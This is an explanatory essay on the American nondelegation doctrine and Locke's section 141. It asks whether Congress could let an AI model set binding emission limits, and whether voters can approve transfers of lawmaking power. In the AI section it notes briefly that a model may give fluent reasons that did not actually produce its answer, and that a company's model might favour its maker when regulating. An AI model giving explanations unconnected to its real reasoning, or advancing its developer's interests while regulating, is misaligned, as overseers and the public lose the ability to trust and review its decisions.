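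Gorsuch doubted that Congress could recover these powers over the President's veto, so he called on the Court to enforce the nondelegation doctrine. This argument is better than his historical one in *Gundy* because it doesn't depend on the founders having shared his test. A landowner who let her steward hire a particular bailiff has reason to reconsider the arrangement if a court then puts the bailiff under a neighbour's orders, even if she was happy with it before. But Gorsuch's remedy is broader than the problem, because it would also take power from agencies that Congress always knew the President controlled.

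A week earlier, on 22 June, the Court had refused without explanation to hear a challenge to how the EPA allocates the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, reported that the challengers had asked the justices to revive the nondelegation doctrine, which the president of the legal group representing them called "broken, possibly beyond repair". It takes four justices to accept a case, so at most three voted to hear this one. The refusal doesn't settle the legal question, though, and justices turn cases away for many reasons.

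### Would a stricter rule make lawmakers more accountable?

Supporters of a stricter rule rely heavily on democratic accountability. They argue that members of Congress can vote for clean air or cheap rural telephones, leave an agency to impose the costs, and then blame the agency and even offer to help constituents complain about it. If Congress had to set those costs itself, voters would know which members had supported them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the majority pointed out that Congress could satisfy the challengers' rule by letting the FCC collect anything up to $5 trillion. Gorsuch answered that even that limit would make members accountable, because each would have to explain a vote for a possible $5 trillion tax, and so Congress would never pass it.

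In *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the argument because a vote to delegate is public, and voters who dislike the results can punish the members who cast it. This is true in principle but difficult in practice. Someone whose phone charge goes up in 2025 would have to trace the increase to an FCC formula and then to a 1996 statute, and many of the members who voted for that statute have since retired.

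Another reply is that voters can hold the President responsible. Kavanaugh argued in *Consumers' Research* that the label "unaccountable bureaucrats" does not really fit agencies under presidential control. After *Slaughter*, it fits the formerly independent agencies less well too. But a voter has only one vote for President to cover thousands of rules, along with wars and court appointments, and a second-term President can't run again. Gorsuch fears that Americans will become the subjects of "quadrennial kings".

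Coenen argues that a stricter doctrine would give more power to the judiciary, the least accountable of the three branches. Able lawyers disagree, for example, about whether "sufficient" gives enough guidance on the phone charge, and under a stricter test life-tenured judges would settle more such questions against the elected branches. Coenen also doubts Gorsuch's claims about liberty and minorities. A Congress that could not delegate might write harsh rules into statutes, which later majorities would struggle to repeal, and it might be unable to set up programmes that poorly represented groups would want. He adds that passing any statute is already difficult, which may be enough to protect against reckless delegation.

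Rao, a federal judge, thinks that protection has weakened. Congress was expected to guard its power because the President is its rival, but she argues that individual members often gain from delegation. They can avoid hard choices and then influence the agency behind the scenes, even though Congress as a whole gets weaker. Eskridge, who debated the question with her, accepts that delegation may reduce accountability but prefers narrow readings of statutes to a strict constitutional ban, which he thinks would make governing far harder.

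Accountability seems to support a modest rule better than Gorsuch's broad one. Congress could vote on a maximum phone charge in little time, and voters would learn something useful from the result. If it also had to vote on the permitted level of each pollutant, it would hold hundreds of votes that almost nobody would follow. The accountability argument is also based less on Locke than its supporters suggest, since his rule applies equally to a hereditary senate that never faces an election.

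### How much of section 141 do the courts enforce?

The Supreme Court states the rule almost as Locke did, saying that legislative power belongs to the legislature and to no one else. In practice, it requires Congress to give instructions when it delegates. This requirement matches neither of the main readings of "transfer". If Locke banned only permanent transfers, the Court is stricter than he was, since an unguided power to make rules would fail its test even if Congress granted it for a month. If he also banned revocable ones, the Court is far more lenient, because it lets agencies make binding rules that Congress never considers. The test also doesn't depend on how hard it would be for Congress to take the power back, a problem that worried Justices Gorsuch and Barrett when they heard the tariff case.

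The Court avoids open conflict with Locke by classifying most rulemaking as execution. In a 1996 passage that Kavanaugh quotes in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Scalia wrote that an official who carries out a statute acts as "the agent of the People" and not as Congress's delegate. On this view, a grant of power breaks Locke's rule in section 141 only when it is so broad that the official is no longer executing anything. But Locke distinguished execution from making new laws, and an agency that decides which business practices are unfair for the whole country seems to do both. Stevens described this more accurately in *Whitman*, though he also conceded that Congress lends out some of its lawmaking power.

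Posner and Vermeule take the Court's explanation to its conclusion. They argue that Congress uses its legislative power when it passes a statute granting authority, however broad, and would delegate that power only if it let outsiders vote on bills or do the other formal work of its members. On their view, a law letting the President make any rule he likes would be valid. This preserves the form of Locke's rule but loses most of its purpose, since he cared about who decides the laws people live under as well as who votes in the assembly.

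The major questions doctrine stops officials from claiming power that Congress never clearly gave them. That is closer to Locke's complaint about lawmakers whom nobody appointed than to his rule in section 141, which forbids lawmakers to transfer their power. When Congress willingly gives power away, the doctrine only requires it to say so clearly.

Rao draws instead on section 94, Locke's account of how early peoples moved lawmaking from one ruler to "collective bodies of men". An agency run by five commissioners from two parties preserved a little of this collective lawmaking. After *Slaughter*, all five may depend on the president alone to keep their jobs, so section 94 gives more reason to worry about delegation than before, even if the statutes are as detailed as ever.

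All the justices who wrote at length in *Consumers' Research* would stop Congress from giving the President unlimited lawmaking power. Scalia's example of what Congress may never do was to "vote all power to the President and adjourn". That is close to the complete surrender that even the narrowest reading of Locke's section 141 forbids. When a delegation is less extreme, American judges can strike down the statute and leave Congress sitting, a milder remedy than any Locke provided. But between 1935 and the middle of 2026, the Supreme Court never struck down a statute for delegating too much power.

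## Could Congress give rulemaking power to an AI system?

Suppose Congress passes this statute: "The system shall set limits on emissions from power stations, and shall update them, so as to maximise net public benefit." The system is an AI model that a private company built and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) licenses. Each limit binds every power station in the country as soon as the system issues it, and owners who exceed it pay a fine. No American court appears to have ruled on a statute like this. Judges developed the existing rules with human delegates in mind, so they would have to decide how far those rules apply to an AI system.

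### Is "net public benefit" an intelligible principle?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr thought a statute giving rulemaking power to an AI system would easily pass the intelligible principle test. A learning algorithm can't run without an objective function, a formula that scores each possible result so the algorithm can search for the highest score. Courts have upheld statutes that told officials only to act in the "public interest". Coglianese and Lehr argued that a goal precise enough to be a formula must be at least as intelligible as that.

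Coglianese and Lehr's example concerned workplace safety, but the system would work the same way for emissions. Programmers list possible limits and build a simulated industry, in which a learning algorithm predicts how each power station would respond to each limit to maximize its profit. Another part of the program, standing in for the EPA, tries every limit and picks the one whose predicted results score highest on the agency's objective function. Coglianese and Lehr doubted that regulators would often know enough about a complex industry to simulate it. The only working example they gave of "rulemaking by robot" was the traffic lights of Los Angeles.

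Even for a system of this kind, the formula needs numbers that the emissions statute doesn't supply. In an invented example, a tighter limit would cost $800 million a year and prevent 100 deaths. The limit would produce a net benefit of $200 million if the formula valued each death avoided at $10 million, but a net loss of $200 million if it used $6 million. If the EPA's programmers choose the value, the precision comes from them and not from Congress. After *Whitman*, an agency can't save a vague statute by reading it more narrowly, and it is hard to see why a programmer could save one by writing a formula. Coglianese and Lehr expected that a Congress willing to authorise such a system would also spell out the objective. That would solve the problem, but "net public benefit" alone doesn't specify how much to value each death avoided.

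Their argument fits large language models less well. These models also have objective functions, but developers use them in training, mostly to reward accurate predictions of text and answers that graders approve of. The statute's goal is not part of those functions. It reaches the model as written words, which the model has to interpret much as an official would. Coglianese and Lehr also assumed that algorithms could not write rules from scratch, so people would have to supply the options. That assumption is out of date. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that senior officials at the Department of Transportation plan to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules within minutes or even seconds.

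The emissions statute might still pass the nondelegation test, because the test is lenient and the statute names an aim and a subject, as the clean air law in *Whitman* did. But limits on every power station affect the whole economy, so a court would expect Congress to give substantial guidance. A 2020 law on hydrofluorocarbons and the EPA's rules under it require an 85 per cent cut in consumption by 2036, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. An AI system would have much less to decide if it had to meet a fixed total like that. Congress could also state what value to put on a life and how much the limits may cost.

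An agency would be in a weaker legal position if it let an AI system set its limits without authorization from Congress. Coglianese and Lehr saw no general bar to this, since administrators already rely on subordinates and instruments, and they expected courts to defer to an agency's reading of its own statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024. Under the major questions doctrine, judges might also require clear authorization from Congress before reading "the Administrator" to mean a machine.

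### From coal producers to racehorses

Courts apply a stricter rule when power goes to someone outside the government. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a statute that bound coal mines to the minimum wages and maximum hours agreed between the largest producers and the miners in their districts. Smaller producers therefore had to obey terms that their rivals had negotiated. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated, rather than to officials, whom it presumed to be disinterested. It held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

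Congress amended the act so that producers only proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, and the Court upheld the amended act in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), these cases established that private bodies may help the government only under an agency that has authority over them and supervises their work. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court added that the agency's approval is enough, however readily the agency gives it.

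Lower courts disagree about how much supervision this takes. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act lets a private corporation propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The corporation also enforces the rules and can open investigations, impose fines and sue without first asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this gives the corporation too much power because the FTC can step in only at the end. Penalties take effect at once unless the FTC or an administrative judge suspends them, and the accused may settle before any review. The Sixth Circuit upheld the act, reasoning that the corporation's sanctions are open to review and that the FTC could make rules requiring the corporation to get permission first. But the challengers there had to show that the act was invalid in every application, which is very hard to do. Petitions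 from both cases were pending at the Supreme Court on 8 September 2026.

The emissions statute delegates more power than the racing act because the racing corporation only proposes rules, while the AI system's limits bind immediately. If a court treated the company that built the model as the delegate, the statute might fail even under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the EPA to approve each limit before it took effect.

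### Is a company's model just a tool?

Coglianese and Lehr thought courts would not treat an algorithm like a private delegate. They argued that an algorithm has no business interests and optimises whatever officials tell it to. That is true of a program that the EPA builds around its own formula, but less so of a general-purpose model whose habits of judgement come from a company's training. AI companies buy a lot of electricity for their data centres, and looser limits on power stations might make it cheaper. Even if nobody at the company thinks about this, its engineers could change the law unintentionally by retraining the model, because the new version might set a different limit for every power station.

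Coglianese and Lehr also relied on officials' power to reject a rule or switch the system off. They conceded that when rules change very quickly, officials might only be able to correct them afterwards. The Fifth Circuit found that kind of late review inadequate for horse racing. But emission limits don't have to change by the second, so officials would have time to check them before they took effect.

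Finally, Coglianese and Lehr argued that an algorithm is only a measuring instrument, like the thermometers that food regulators use in working out the best temperature for storing fish. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), an appeals court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company's measurements of local radio markets because the commission still decided which combinations of stations served the public interest. But a thermometer only measures the fish's temperature, and regulators still have to decide how much spoilage is acceptable. A system that maximises "net public benefit" makes that kind of decision itself when it weighs deaths against electricity bills.

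A court might ask whether the recipient is private. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government because Congress had created it by statute for public purposes and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. That test was made for corporations, and a model has no directors, but a model that the EPA trained and ran itself would surely count as part of the agency. The ordinary intelligible principle test would then apply.

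A federal court in New York decided a case close to this issue in May 2026. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had helped cancel grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Judge McMahon (2026) wrote in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the agency terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE had given ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the Miami Herald, the employee who did this testified that he had not defined DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it.

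The government described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step". According to the legal site SDNY Blog, McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She held that the cancellations were unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination, and she found that nobody had carried out a "meaningful review" of ChatGPT's explanations. She treated the model as the officials' tool, but she was deciding who was to blame for an unlawful act, and an official can be responsible for a decision without having properly made it. She did not have to decide whether Congress could have given ChatGPT the power to choose.

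Courts would do best to ask who controls the model's answers. If only the EPA can set or change the options and the formula, the system is the agency's tool. If the company can shift the limits by retraining the model, the company is a private delegate. If neither can predict how the model will interpret "net public benefit", it is hard to name any person who decided on the limit, which is a problem under another part of the Constitution.

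### Who would hold the office?

The Appointments Clause controls how the government chooses its officers, normally by presidential appointment with the Senate's consent. Under the tests the Congressional Research Service describes, an officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law. Setting binding national emission limits is clearly significant authority, and the statute gives the task to the system indefinitely.

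A machine could hardly fill the position, because the Constitution requires officers to take an oath and allows Congress to impeach them, and neither makes much sense for software. Calling the system a contractor's product might not help. Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that when Congress gives government power to a private entity, the entity's directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. If Berry is right, the President might have to appoint the people who run the AI company before its model could set any limits.

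A possible reply is that nobody thinks a traffic signal in Los Angeles holds an office, even though it controls when drivers may go. City officials decided that drivers must stop at red, and the software only chooses when the light changes. A system choosing from a list of emission limits written by officials could be defended in much the same way. But if Congress gives the system only a broad goal, officials have decided very little in advance. The Appointments Clause is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to this statute than the intelligible principle test. Congress could avoid this obstacle by requiring the Senate-confirmed head of the EPA to adopt each limit personally.

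### Can a model's reasons survive review?

The head of the EPA would then have to justify the limits. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court said in *State Farm* (1983) that a rule can fail because the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence.

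Coglianese and Lehr expected agencies' use of machine learning to survive judicial review. An agency would have to disclose the objective, the method and the input data, but judges usually defer to agencies on technical predictions. The Supreme Court once accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that long-term storage of radioactive waste would have no environmental impact. But Coglianese and Lehr admitted that analysts could explain how an algorithm reaches its highest score without being able to say that one thing causes another. Agencies normally justify a rule by showing cause and effect, for instance that a pollutant damages the lungs.

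A language model can write fluent reasons for any limit, but nothing guarantees that those reasons produced its answer, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out. Officials sometimes hide their real reasons too, but they can lose their jobs for signing a false explanation, whereas a model's false explanation may just be a fault in its training.

Frequent updates would add to the difficulty. Coglianese and Lehr thought each new limit would normally count as a new rule, so the agency would have to publish a proposal and consider public comments unless it had good cause to skip these steps. They also considered a single rule letting an algorithm keep setting the limits by itself, but conceded that the need to give reasons might make such a rule legally problematic.

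If the system gave every power station its own limit, it could issue thousands of individual orders, and some owners might be entitled to a hearing. Courts don't generally require a hearing before an agency makes a rule for a large class of people, but they may require one if an order singles out a few people on individual grounds. To decide, a court would weigh the owner's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government of providing them.

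### An official who signs everything

If the head of the EPA signed whatever the system produced, that would probably satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine under *Consumers' Research*, but it might well violate the Administrative Procedure Act. Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, discuss a DOGE plan to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. They argue that an agency must explain why it chose a model, how it prompted the model and why it trusts the results. They also think Congress expected officials to reason through a problem themselves, and they quote an appeals court that reviewed computer modelling in 1981 and insisted that responsibility for the decision stay "with the agency rather than the computer".

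Part of Ascher and Lewis's case rests on the mistakes that language models make, such as inventing facts or losing track of long documents. That part weakens as models improve. But officials must consider the evidence however accurate the model is, and an official who doesn't read a flawless report hasn't considered the evidence. They call their analysis provisional and accept that agencies may keep people more involved than DOGE proposed.

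Journalists have found mostly more modest uses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether public comments support a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), and the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* suggests that language models may also be good at finding weaknesses in draft rules. Even so, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

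But the Administrative Procedure Act is an ordinary statute, so Congress could exempt the emission limits from it. Owners could still rely on the Constitution's due process guarantee, but they would lose their main way of arguing that the head of the EPA had signed a limit without thinking about it.

### If the agency no longer has the expertise

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) raise an objection that applies even if an official lawfully signs the rules. The usual defence of delegation is that agencies have the expertise to govern a complicated society and can respond quickly when conditions change, while Congress lacks that expertise and speed. Calo and Citron argue that agencies give up the abilities that justified their power if they hand their decisions to software they don't understand.

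Their main example is from Arkansas, which in 2016 stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people were left for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, and its designers and sellers could not or would not explain it either. A fraud detection system in Michigan was wrong 85 per cent of the time.

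Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits tend to expose the worst systems, although many other failures may never reach a court. Most of their cases involve states rather than federal agencies. The Arkansas program was also far simpler than a current AI model, which might have more expertise in emissions than anyone at the EPA and could respond to new evidence within hours. These abilities would answer much of their complaint about bad decisions.

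If the model has the expertise and the EPA only signs, there is no clear reason to involve the EPA, because Congress could consult the model itself. Calo and Citron write, "A Congress of machines has no need for a middle person." Congress could even have the model draft the limits and then vote them into law. This would involve no delegation of lawmaking power, at least in form, though members might read the limits no more carefully than the head of the EPA did. Calo and Citron would keep agencies and let them use AI, but only where the technology strengthens the expertise and flexibility that justify delegating to them.

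### Borrowing limits from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, is more hopeful about what administrative law can offer people deciding when to let AI systems help govern AI. He argues that legislatures have faced a similar problem with agencies, which know more than the legislators who oversee them and may drift from their original purpose. Courts can't always judge whether an agency's answer is right, but they can check whether it considered the evidence, gave reasons and listened to the public.

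Caputo would apply similar checks to AI systems. People would delegate for limited purposes, and might keep some subjects, such as the military use of autonomous AI, under close human direction. Systems would have to give reasons and respond to public comments. He hopes researchers will learn to check those reasons by examining a model's internal workings or reading the intermediate steps it writes out. This could be more reliable than the way courts check human officials' reasons, but the methods are still imperfect. Caputo calls his proposal preliminary and says administrative law doesn't fit every problem in AI governance.

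Under his limits, the emissions statute would have Congress set a total for emissions and a value for each life saved, and the AI system would propose emissions limits consistent with both. The EPA would publish the proposals with their reasons, take comments and decide. Such a statute would very probably be lawful today, but the AI system would advise the EPA and no longer have the power to make rules.

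Caputo's own subject, the regulation of AI, raises a conflict of interest that emission limits for power stations do not. In one of his examples, an AI system proposes how dangerous another system must look before its developer has to test it thoroughly. If a company's model proposed these thresholds, it would be helping to regulate its maker and its maker's competitors, which is uncomfortably close to the arrangement that the Court condemned in *Carter Coal*.

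## Can the people approve a transfer that their legislature may not make?

In section 141, Locke denies lawmakers the power to appoint other lawmakers and reserves that power for the people. "The People alone can appoint the Form of the Commonwealth", he wrote, and they do it by deciding who will hold the power of making laws. If a majority of voters agreed to give that power to somebody new, the objection that the people had not appointed him would seem to disappear. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as a decision of the people, which Locke left vague.

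### What a majority may do with lawmaking

Political theorists now call the people's power to set up or change their form of government "constituent power". The French pamphleteer Sieyès made the term famous in 1789, when he argued that a body with delegated power cannot alter the terms of its delegation. Locke had the idea, though he didn't use the term. In section 134 he called the establishing of the legislative "the first and fundamental positive Law of all Commonwealths", which puts it before any law the legislative makes.

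In sections 95 to 99, Locke gives this power to the majority, because each member promised on joining to accept what most of them decide. He thought that promise would mean nothing if each member stayed as free as before. But the majority's authority extends only as far as that promise, and members give up only the power that their society's purposes require.

Within those purposes, the majority may give the lawmaking power to many people, a few or one (section 132). If it grants the power only for a time, it may afterwards "dispose of it again anew into what hands they please". It may even choose a few people and their heirs. Some of those heirs may not yet be born, so a people can evidently approve a method of finding its lawmakers without approving each of them by name.

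It is harder to say when the people may use this power. Locke did not suggest asking them when he considered a real legislature that needed changing while it was still in office. In section 157 he discussed England's decayed boroughs, one of which had hardly more housing than a sheepcote but sent as many members to Parliament as a whole county. He accepted that only the people could alter the legislative, but wrote that they have "no power to act as long as the government stands", and that the problem was therefore thought to have no remedy. His own remedy, in section 158, was to let the king redistribute the seats, because he thought this would restore the old legislative and not create a new one.

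Section 198 offers more support for letting the people approve such a transfer. Locke wrote that a usurper has no title until the people "are both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented" to his power. A lawmaker whom nobody appointed can therefore become lawful if the people later approve, as long as they could have refused.

Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte tested that condition in France in December 1851. After dissolving the assembly by force and arresting many of his opponents, he asked the voters to delegate to him the power to draw up a constitution. More than seven million voted yes and about 650,000 voted no. The question was clear, but large parts of the country were under martial law, and a no vote might not have removed him. The result shows that people consented, but not that they did so freely, as Locke's standard requires.

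### Permission in advance

A people could avoid the problem of timing by giving its permission at the start. Thomas Rutherforth, an eighteenth-century writer on natural law, considered this possibility after finding section 141 "decisive" against rulers who give their power away. Mortenson and Bagley describe how he separated the amount of power a ruler has from the terms on which he holds it. A tenant for life may farm every field of a great estate but have no right to sell any of it, while the owner of a cottage can sell it. Similarly, a king may have complete power to make laws but no right to transfer that power.

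So far Rutherforth agreed with Locke. Then he asked whether the people, "as they gave the legislative power", could not "likewise, give a right of transferring that power". He thought they could. Such an arrangement would probably have many inconveniences, he wrote, "but none of them show it to be impossible".

This answer turns Locke's rule into a default that a constitution can override. Locke said that the people gave their lawmakers power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Rutherforth reads that as a claim about what a particular people granted, so another people might have granted more. Lawmakers cannot transfer their power unless their constitution contains a clause allowing it, and if it does, any dispute will be about how far the clause extends.

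Mortenson and Bagley call this reworking of Locke somewhat tendentious and don't think it is the best reading of him. They give no detailed reason, but their account of section 141 suggests one. They read the section as an attack on the theory that peoples had surrendered all their power to their kings, and say that Parliament could no more enslave the people than the people could enslave themselves. If a clause in the original grant were enough to permit the transfer, a defender of absolute monarchy would only have to claim that the people had agreed to such a clause.

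Locke's text supports Rutherforth more than they allow. Locke limited the legislature's power to what the people's grant conveyed, so a wider grant should mean a wider power. And if a people may let birth determine its next lawmaker, it isn't obvious why it may not let the present lawmaker choose. One possible reason is that under hereditary succession the people's own rule picks the heir, whereas a king who may name anyone he likes makes a legislator himself.

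Rutherforth therefore answers the argument from the grant better than he answers the argument from consent. Lawmakers who have permission to transfer their power do not exceed their authority by doing so. But section 141 also says that people are bound by laws "made by such Men, and in such Forms", and a people that lets its lawmakers appoint anybody has agreed to neither the men nor the forms. A clause that names the recipient and the subjects would come much closer to real consent.

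### A parliament that voted itself out of existence

In 1799 Ireland shared a king with Great Britain but had its own parliament in Dublin. After the Irish rebellion of 1798, the British government proposed to merge the two parliaments into one at Westminster. The barrister William Plunket, in *Speeches at the Bar and in the Senate*, argued that the Irish Parliament had no power to agree.

On 22 January he told its members, almost in the words of section 141, that they held their seats to make laws and not legislatures, and that they could exercise their functions but not transfer them. In another speech, of which only a fragment survives, he staked his reputation as a constitutional lawyer on the claim that if Parliament passed the Union against the people's consent, "their act will want all the attributes of a law". He granted that no one under the constitution could overrule Parliament,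 but denied that this made everything Parliament did lawful. He called its supposed omnipotence, taken literally, "impious blasphemy".

Plunket was not a revolutionary, and the memoir printed with his speeches calls him a lifelong disciple of Edmund Burke, a leading critic of the French Revolution. Burke had written in 1790, in a passage that Mortenson and Bagley quote, that a king may abdicate for himself but not for the monarchy, and that the House of Commons "cannot renounce its share of authority".

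The British prime minister, Pitt, replied on 31 January in *Speech of the Right Honourable William Pitt, in the House of Commons*. He argued that if Parliament needed fresh authority from the voters for every great change, it had acted unlawfully when it gave seats to Wales, altered the qualifications of voters and settled who would inherit the Crown. The Irish Parliament had let Catholics vote in 1793 without first consulting the Protestants who elected it. The jurist William Blackstone had already supplied the legal theory in the 1760s, when he wrote that Parliament could remake even its own constitution, and that Locke's view of the people's power, however just in theory, could not guide any government then existing.

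Most of Pitt's examples don't answer the objection. A parliament that admits new voters or new members changes itself but still makes the laws. The union of England and Scotland in 1707 is a better precedent, since Scotland's parliament voted to end its separate existence. But it shows only that such a transfer had happened once before and that the courts had accepted it.

Ireland kept a share of the power, as Pitt's side could also say, because it would send 100 members to a House of Commons of 658. But Irish voters had previously chosen a legislature of their own. Their members now made up about 15 per cent of the House, so they could all vote against a law for Ireland and still lose.

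The Irish Commons at first narrowly sided with Plunket. The government won one division by 106 votes to 105, then lost another by 109 to 104. It spent the next year buying support with peerages, offices and money, and then won by 158 to 115. It refused its opponents' request for a general election before the final decision. Voters had last elected a parliament in 1797, when nobody had put the Union to them.

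Plunket's own seat shows a weakness in his case. He sat for Charlemont, a borough whose patron, the earl of Charlemont, in practice picked its members. Catholics, who were most of the population, could not sit in Parliament. The people whose grant of power Plunket was defending had therefore granted little. This doesn't help Pitt, because a parliament that represented the Irish so badly had a weak claim to govern them and an even weaker one to transfer that power to anyone else.

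People might still have approved the Union afterwards by accepting it, as Plunket did. In 1803 he helped to prosecute Robert Emmet, the leader of a small rising in Dublin, and told the jury that loyal men who had opposed the "transfer" of their parliament had rallied to the throne. He later became Lord Chancellor of Ireland. But men who go on practising law under a new government have not necessarily authorised it, and the Irish of 1803 had no peaceful way to refuse. Other opponents of the Union argued for decades that the passage of time could never make it valid. Irish voters finally gave a clear answer in the general election of 1918, when a party that rejected Westminster altogether won 73 of the 105 Irish seats.

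East Germany's parliament did something similar in 1990 and had a far better claim. On 23 August it voted by 294 to 62 to join the Federal Republic, which ended both the East German state and the parliament itself. Its members had won their seats only five months earlier, in the country's first free parliamentary election. Unification was the main issue in that election. Turnout was 93 per cent, and the alliance that promised the fastest unification won 48 per cent of the vote.

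An election can therefore come close to consent when everyone knows that a transfer is coming and the parties disagree about it, but it is still an imprecise way to consent. The two governments negotiated the terms of unification after the election, so an East German who wanted unity but disliked the terms had no separate way to reject them.

### When a legislature asks the voters

A referendum on a single question seems to avoid that difficulty. But in the mid-nineteenth century, several American courts held that a legislature could not let voters decide whether a statute took effect. Mortenson and Bagley note that state courts' nondelegation doctrine often grew out of cases like these.

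In *Rice v. Foster* (1847), Delaware's highest court struck down a statute that let the voters of each county decide whether to permit the retail sale of liquor. Chief Justice Booth reasoned that the people had given a legislature the power to make laws and could not take back any part of it while their constitution remained in force. Lawmakers held that power in trust, so they could not transfer it even to the whole people of the state, let alone to the people of one county. Locke had likewise written that a people under a lasting government cannot take back its power at will.

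New York's highest court decided *Barto v. Himrod* six years later. In 1849 the legislature had passed a free public schools act that would take effect only if a majority of the state's voters approved it. They approved it by more than two to one, but the court held the act void. Chief Judge Ruggles wrote that the legislature had no power to submit the law to the people, and that the people had no power to bind one another by voting on it.

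The state's lawyers could point out that statutes often depend on a later event, as when the US Congress let a trade ban revive if the President found that France had stopped seizing ships. Ruggles reasoned that France's conduct changed the circumstances and so gave Congress a reason to want a different law, while a popular vote changed only who had decided that the law was a good idea.

The decision protected the people's grant of power by throwing out what the people had just chosen. That seems less perverse from the point of view of the voters who lost. Suppose five sisters own a farm and agree in writing that a manager will run it, and that they can change this arrangement only at a formal meeting after a month's notice. The manager wants to borrow money, so he telephones each sister, and three tell him to go ahead. The other two can fairly object that they agreed to be bound by the manager's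 judgement or by a proper meeting, and have had neither. The New Yorkers who opposed the school act had likewise agreed to obey laws that their representatives debated and took responsibility for, not whatever most of their neighbours preferred on a given day.

Still, the decision allows the legislature's own constituents less power than it might. A legislature that passes a complete statute and makes it depend on a popular vote has arguably used its judgement already, since it has decided that the law is desirable if the public supports it. The court took roughly this view in *Locke's Appeal* (1873), the Pennsylvania liquor case, holding that a legislature cannot delegate the power to make a law but can make a law that depends on a fact others determine. It treated the result of a local vote as such a fact.

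The US Supreme Court went further in *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976). Voters in Eastlake, Ohio, had amended the city's charter so that any change in permitted land use needed 55 per cent of the vote in a referendum. A developer wanted to build a block of flats on land zoned for light industry. The city council agreed, but the voters refused. Ohio's supreme court held that the charter delegated legislative power to the voters without giving them standards to follow.

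Chief Justice Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, answered that a referendum is not a delegation, because all power comes from the people, who may keep some of it when they set up a legislature. He distinguished older cases in which cities had let a few neighbouring landowners decide what someone could build, because those landowners were not the people as a whole. Two of the dissenters, Justices Stevens and Brennan, were more worried about fairness to the developer, and thought a city-wide vote was a poor way to decide what one owner could do with one plot.

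*Eastlake* contradicts the older cases less than it appears to. Ohio's constitution expressly reserved the referendum to the people of each city, so Eastlake's voters were using a power they had never given away. New York's constitution of 1846, which was in force when the school act passed, contained no such provision for ordinary laws. From 1898, many states amended their constitutions to let voters propose or veto statutes, and after that the reasoning of *Barto* hardly applied in those states.

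All these cases concerned laws referred to the voters, and none involved a new lawmaker. The voters of Eastlake could refuse a block of flats one year and allow it the next, but a people that gives lawmaking to another body may not get a later vote. If the form of approval mattered for a law on free schools, it matters more for a change in who makes the laws.

### Conventions and Article V

The Americans who wrote the US Constitution faced this problem because they wanted to move a large part of the states' lawmaking power to a new Congress. On 23 July 1787 the Philadelphia convention discussed whether the state legislatures could approve the plan. George Mason of Virginia said the legislatures had no power to approve it, because the state constitutions had created them and they "cannot be greater than their creators". The convention decided that voters in each state would choose delegates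 to a special convention, which would consider the plan.

In 1776 the town of Concord, Massachusetts, objected to the state legislature's plan to draft a constitution, arguing that a constitution the legislature could alter would give no security against the legislature. The legislature drafted one anyway, and in 1778 the towns rejected it by nearly five to one. A separate convention then wrote another, which the towns approved in 1780.

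The federal Constitution also broke the existing rules. The Articles of Confederation required every state's legislature to agree to any change, but the new plan was to take effect once conventions in nine of the thirteen states had accepted it. James Madison admitted in *The Federalist* that the Philadelphia convention might have exceeded its instructions, but argued that the people's approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities". By this argument, popular consent would cure a breach of procedure as well as a lack of authority.

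Rhode Island's ratification of the Constitution shows how much the choice of procedure can matter. In March 1788 the state put the Constitution to a popular vote. Supporters mostly boycotted it, and the voters rejected the Constitution by about 2,700 to 240. Two years later, under heavy pressure from the other states, a convention ratified it by 34 votes to 32. Anyone who says that the people of Rhode Island consented has to explain why the convention counted instead of the popular vote.

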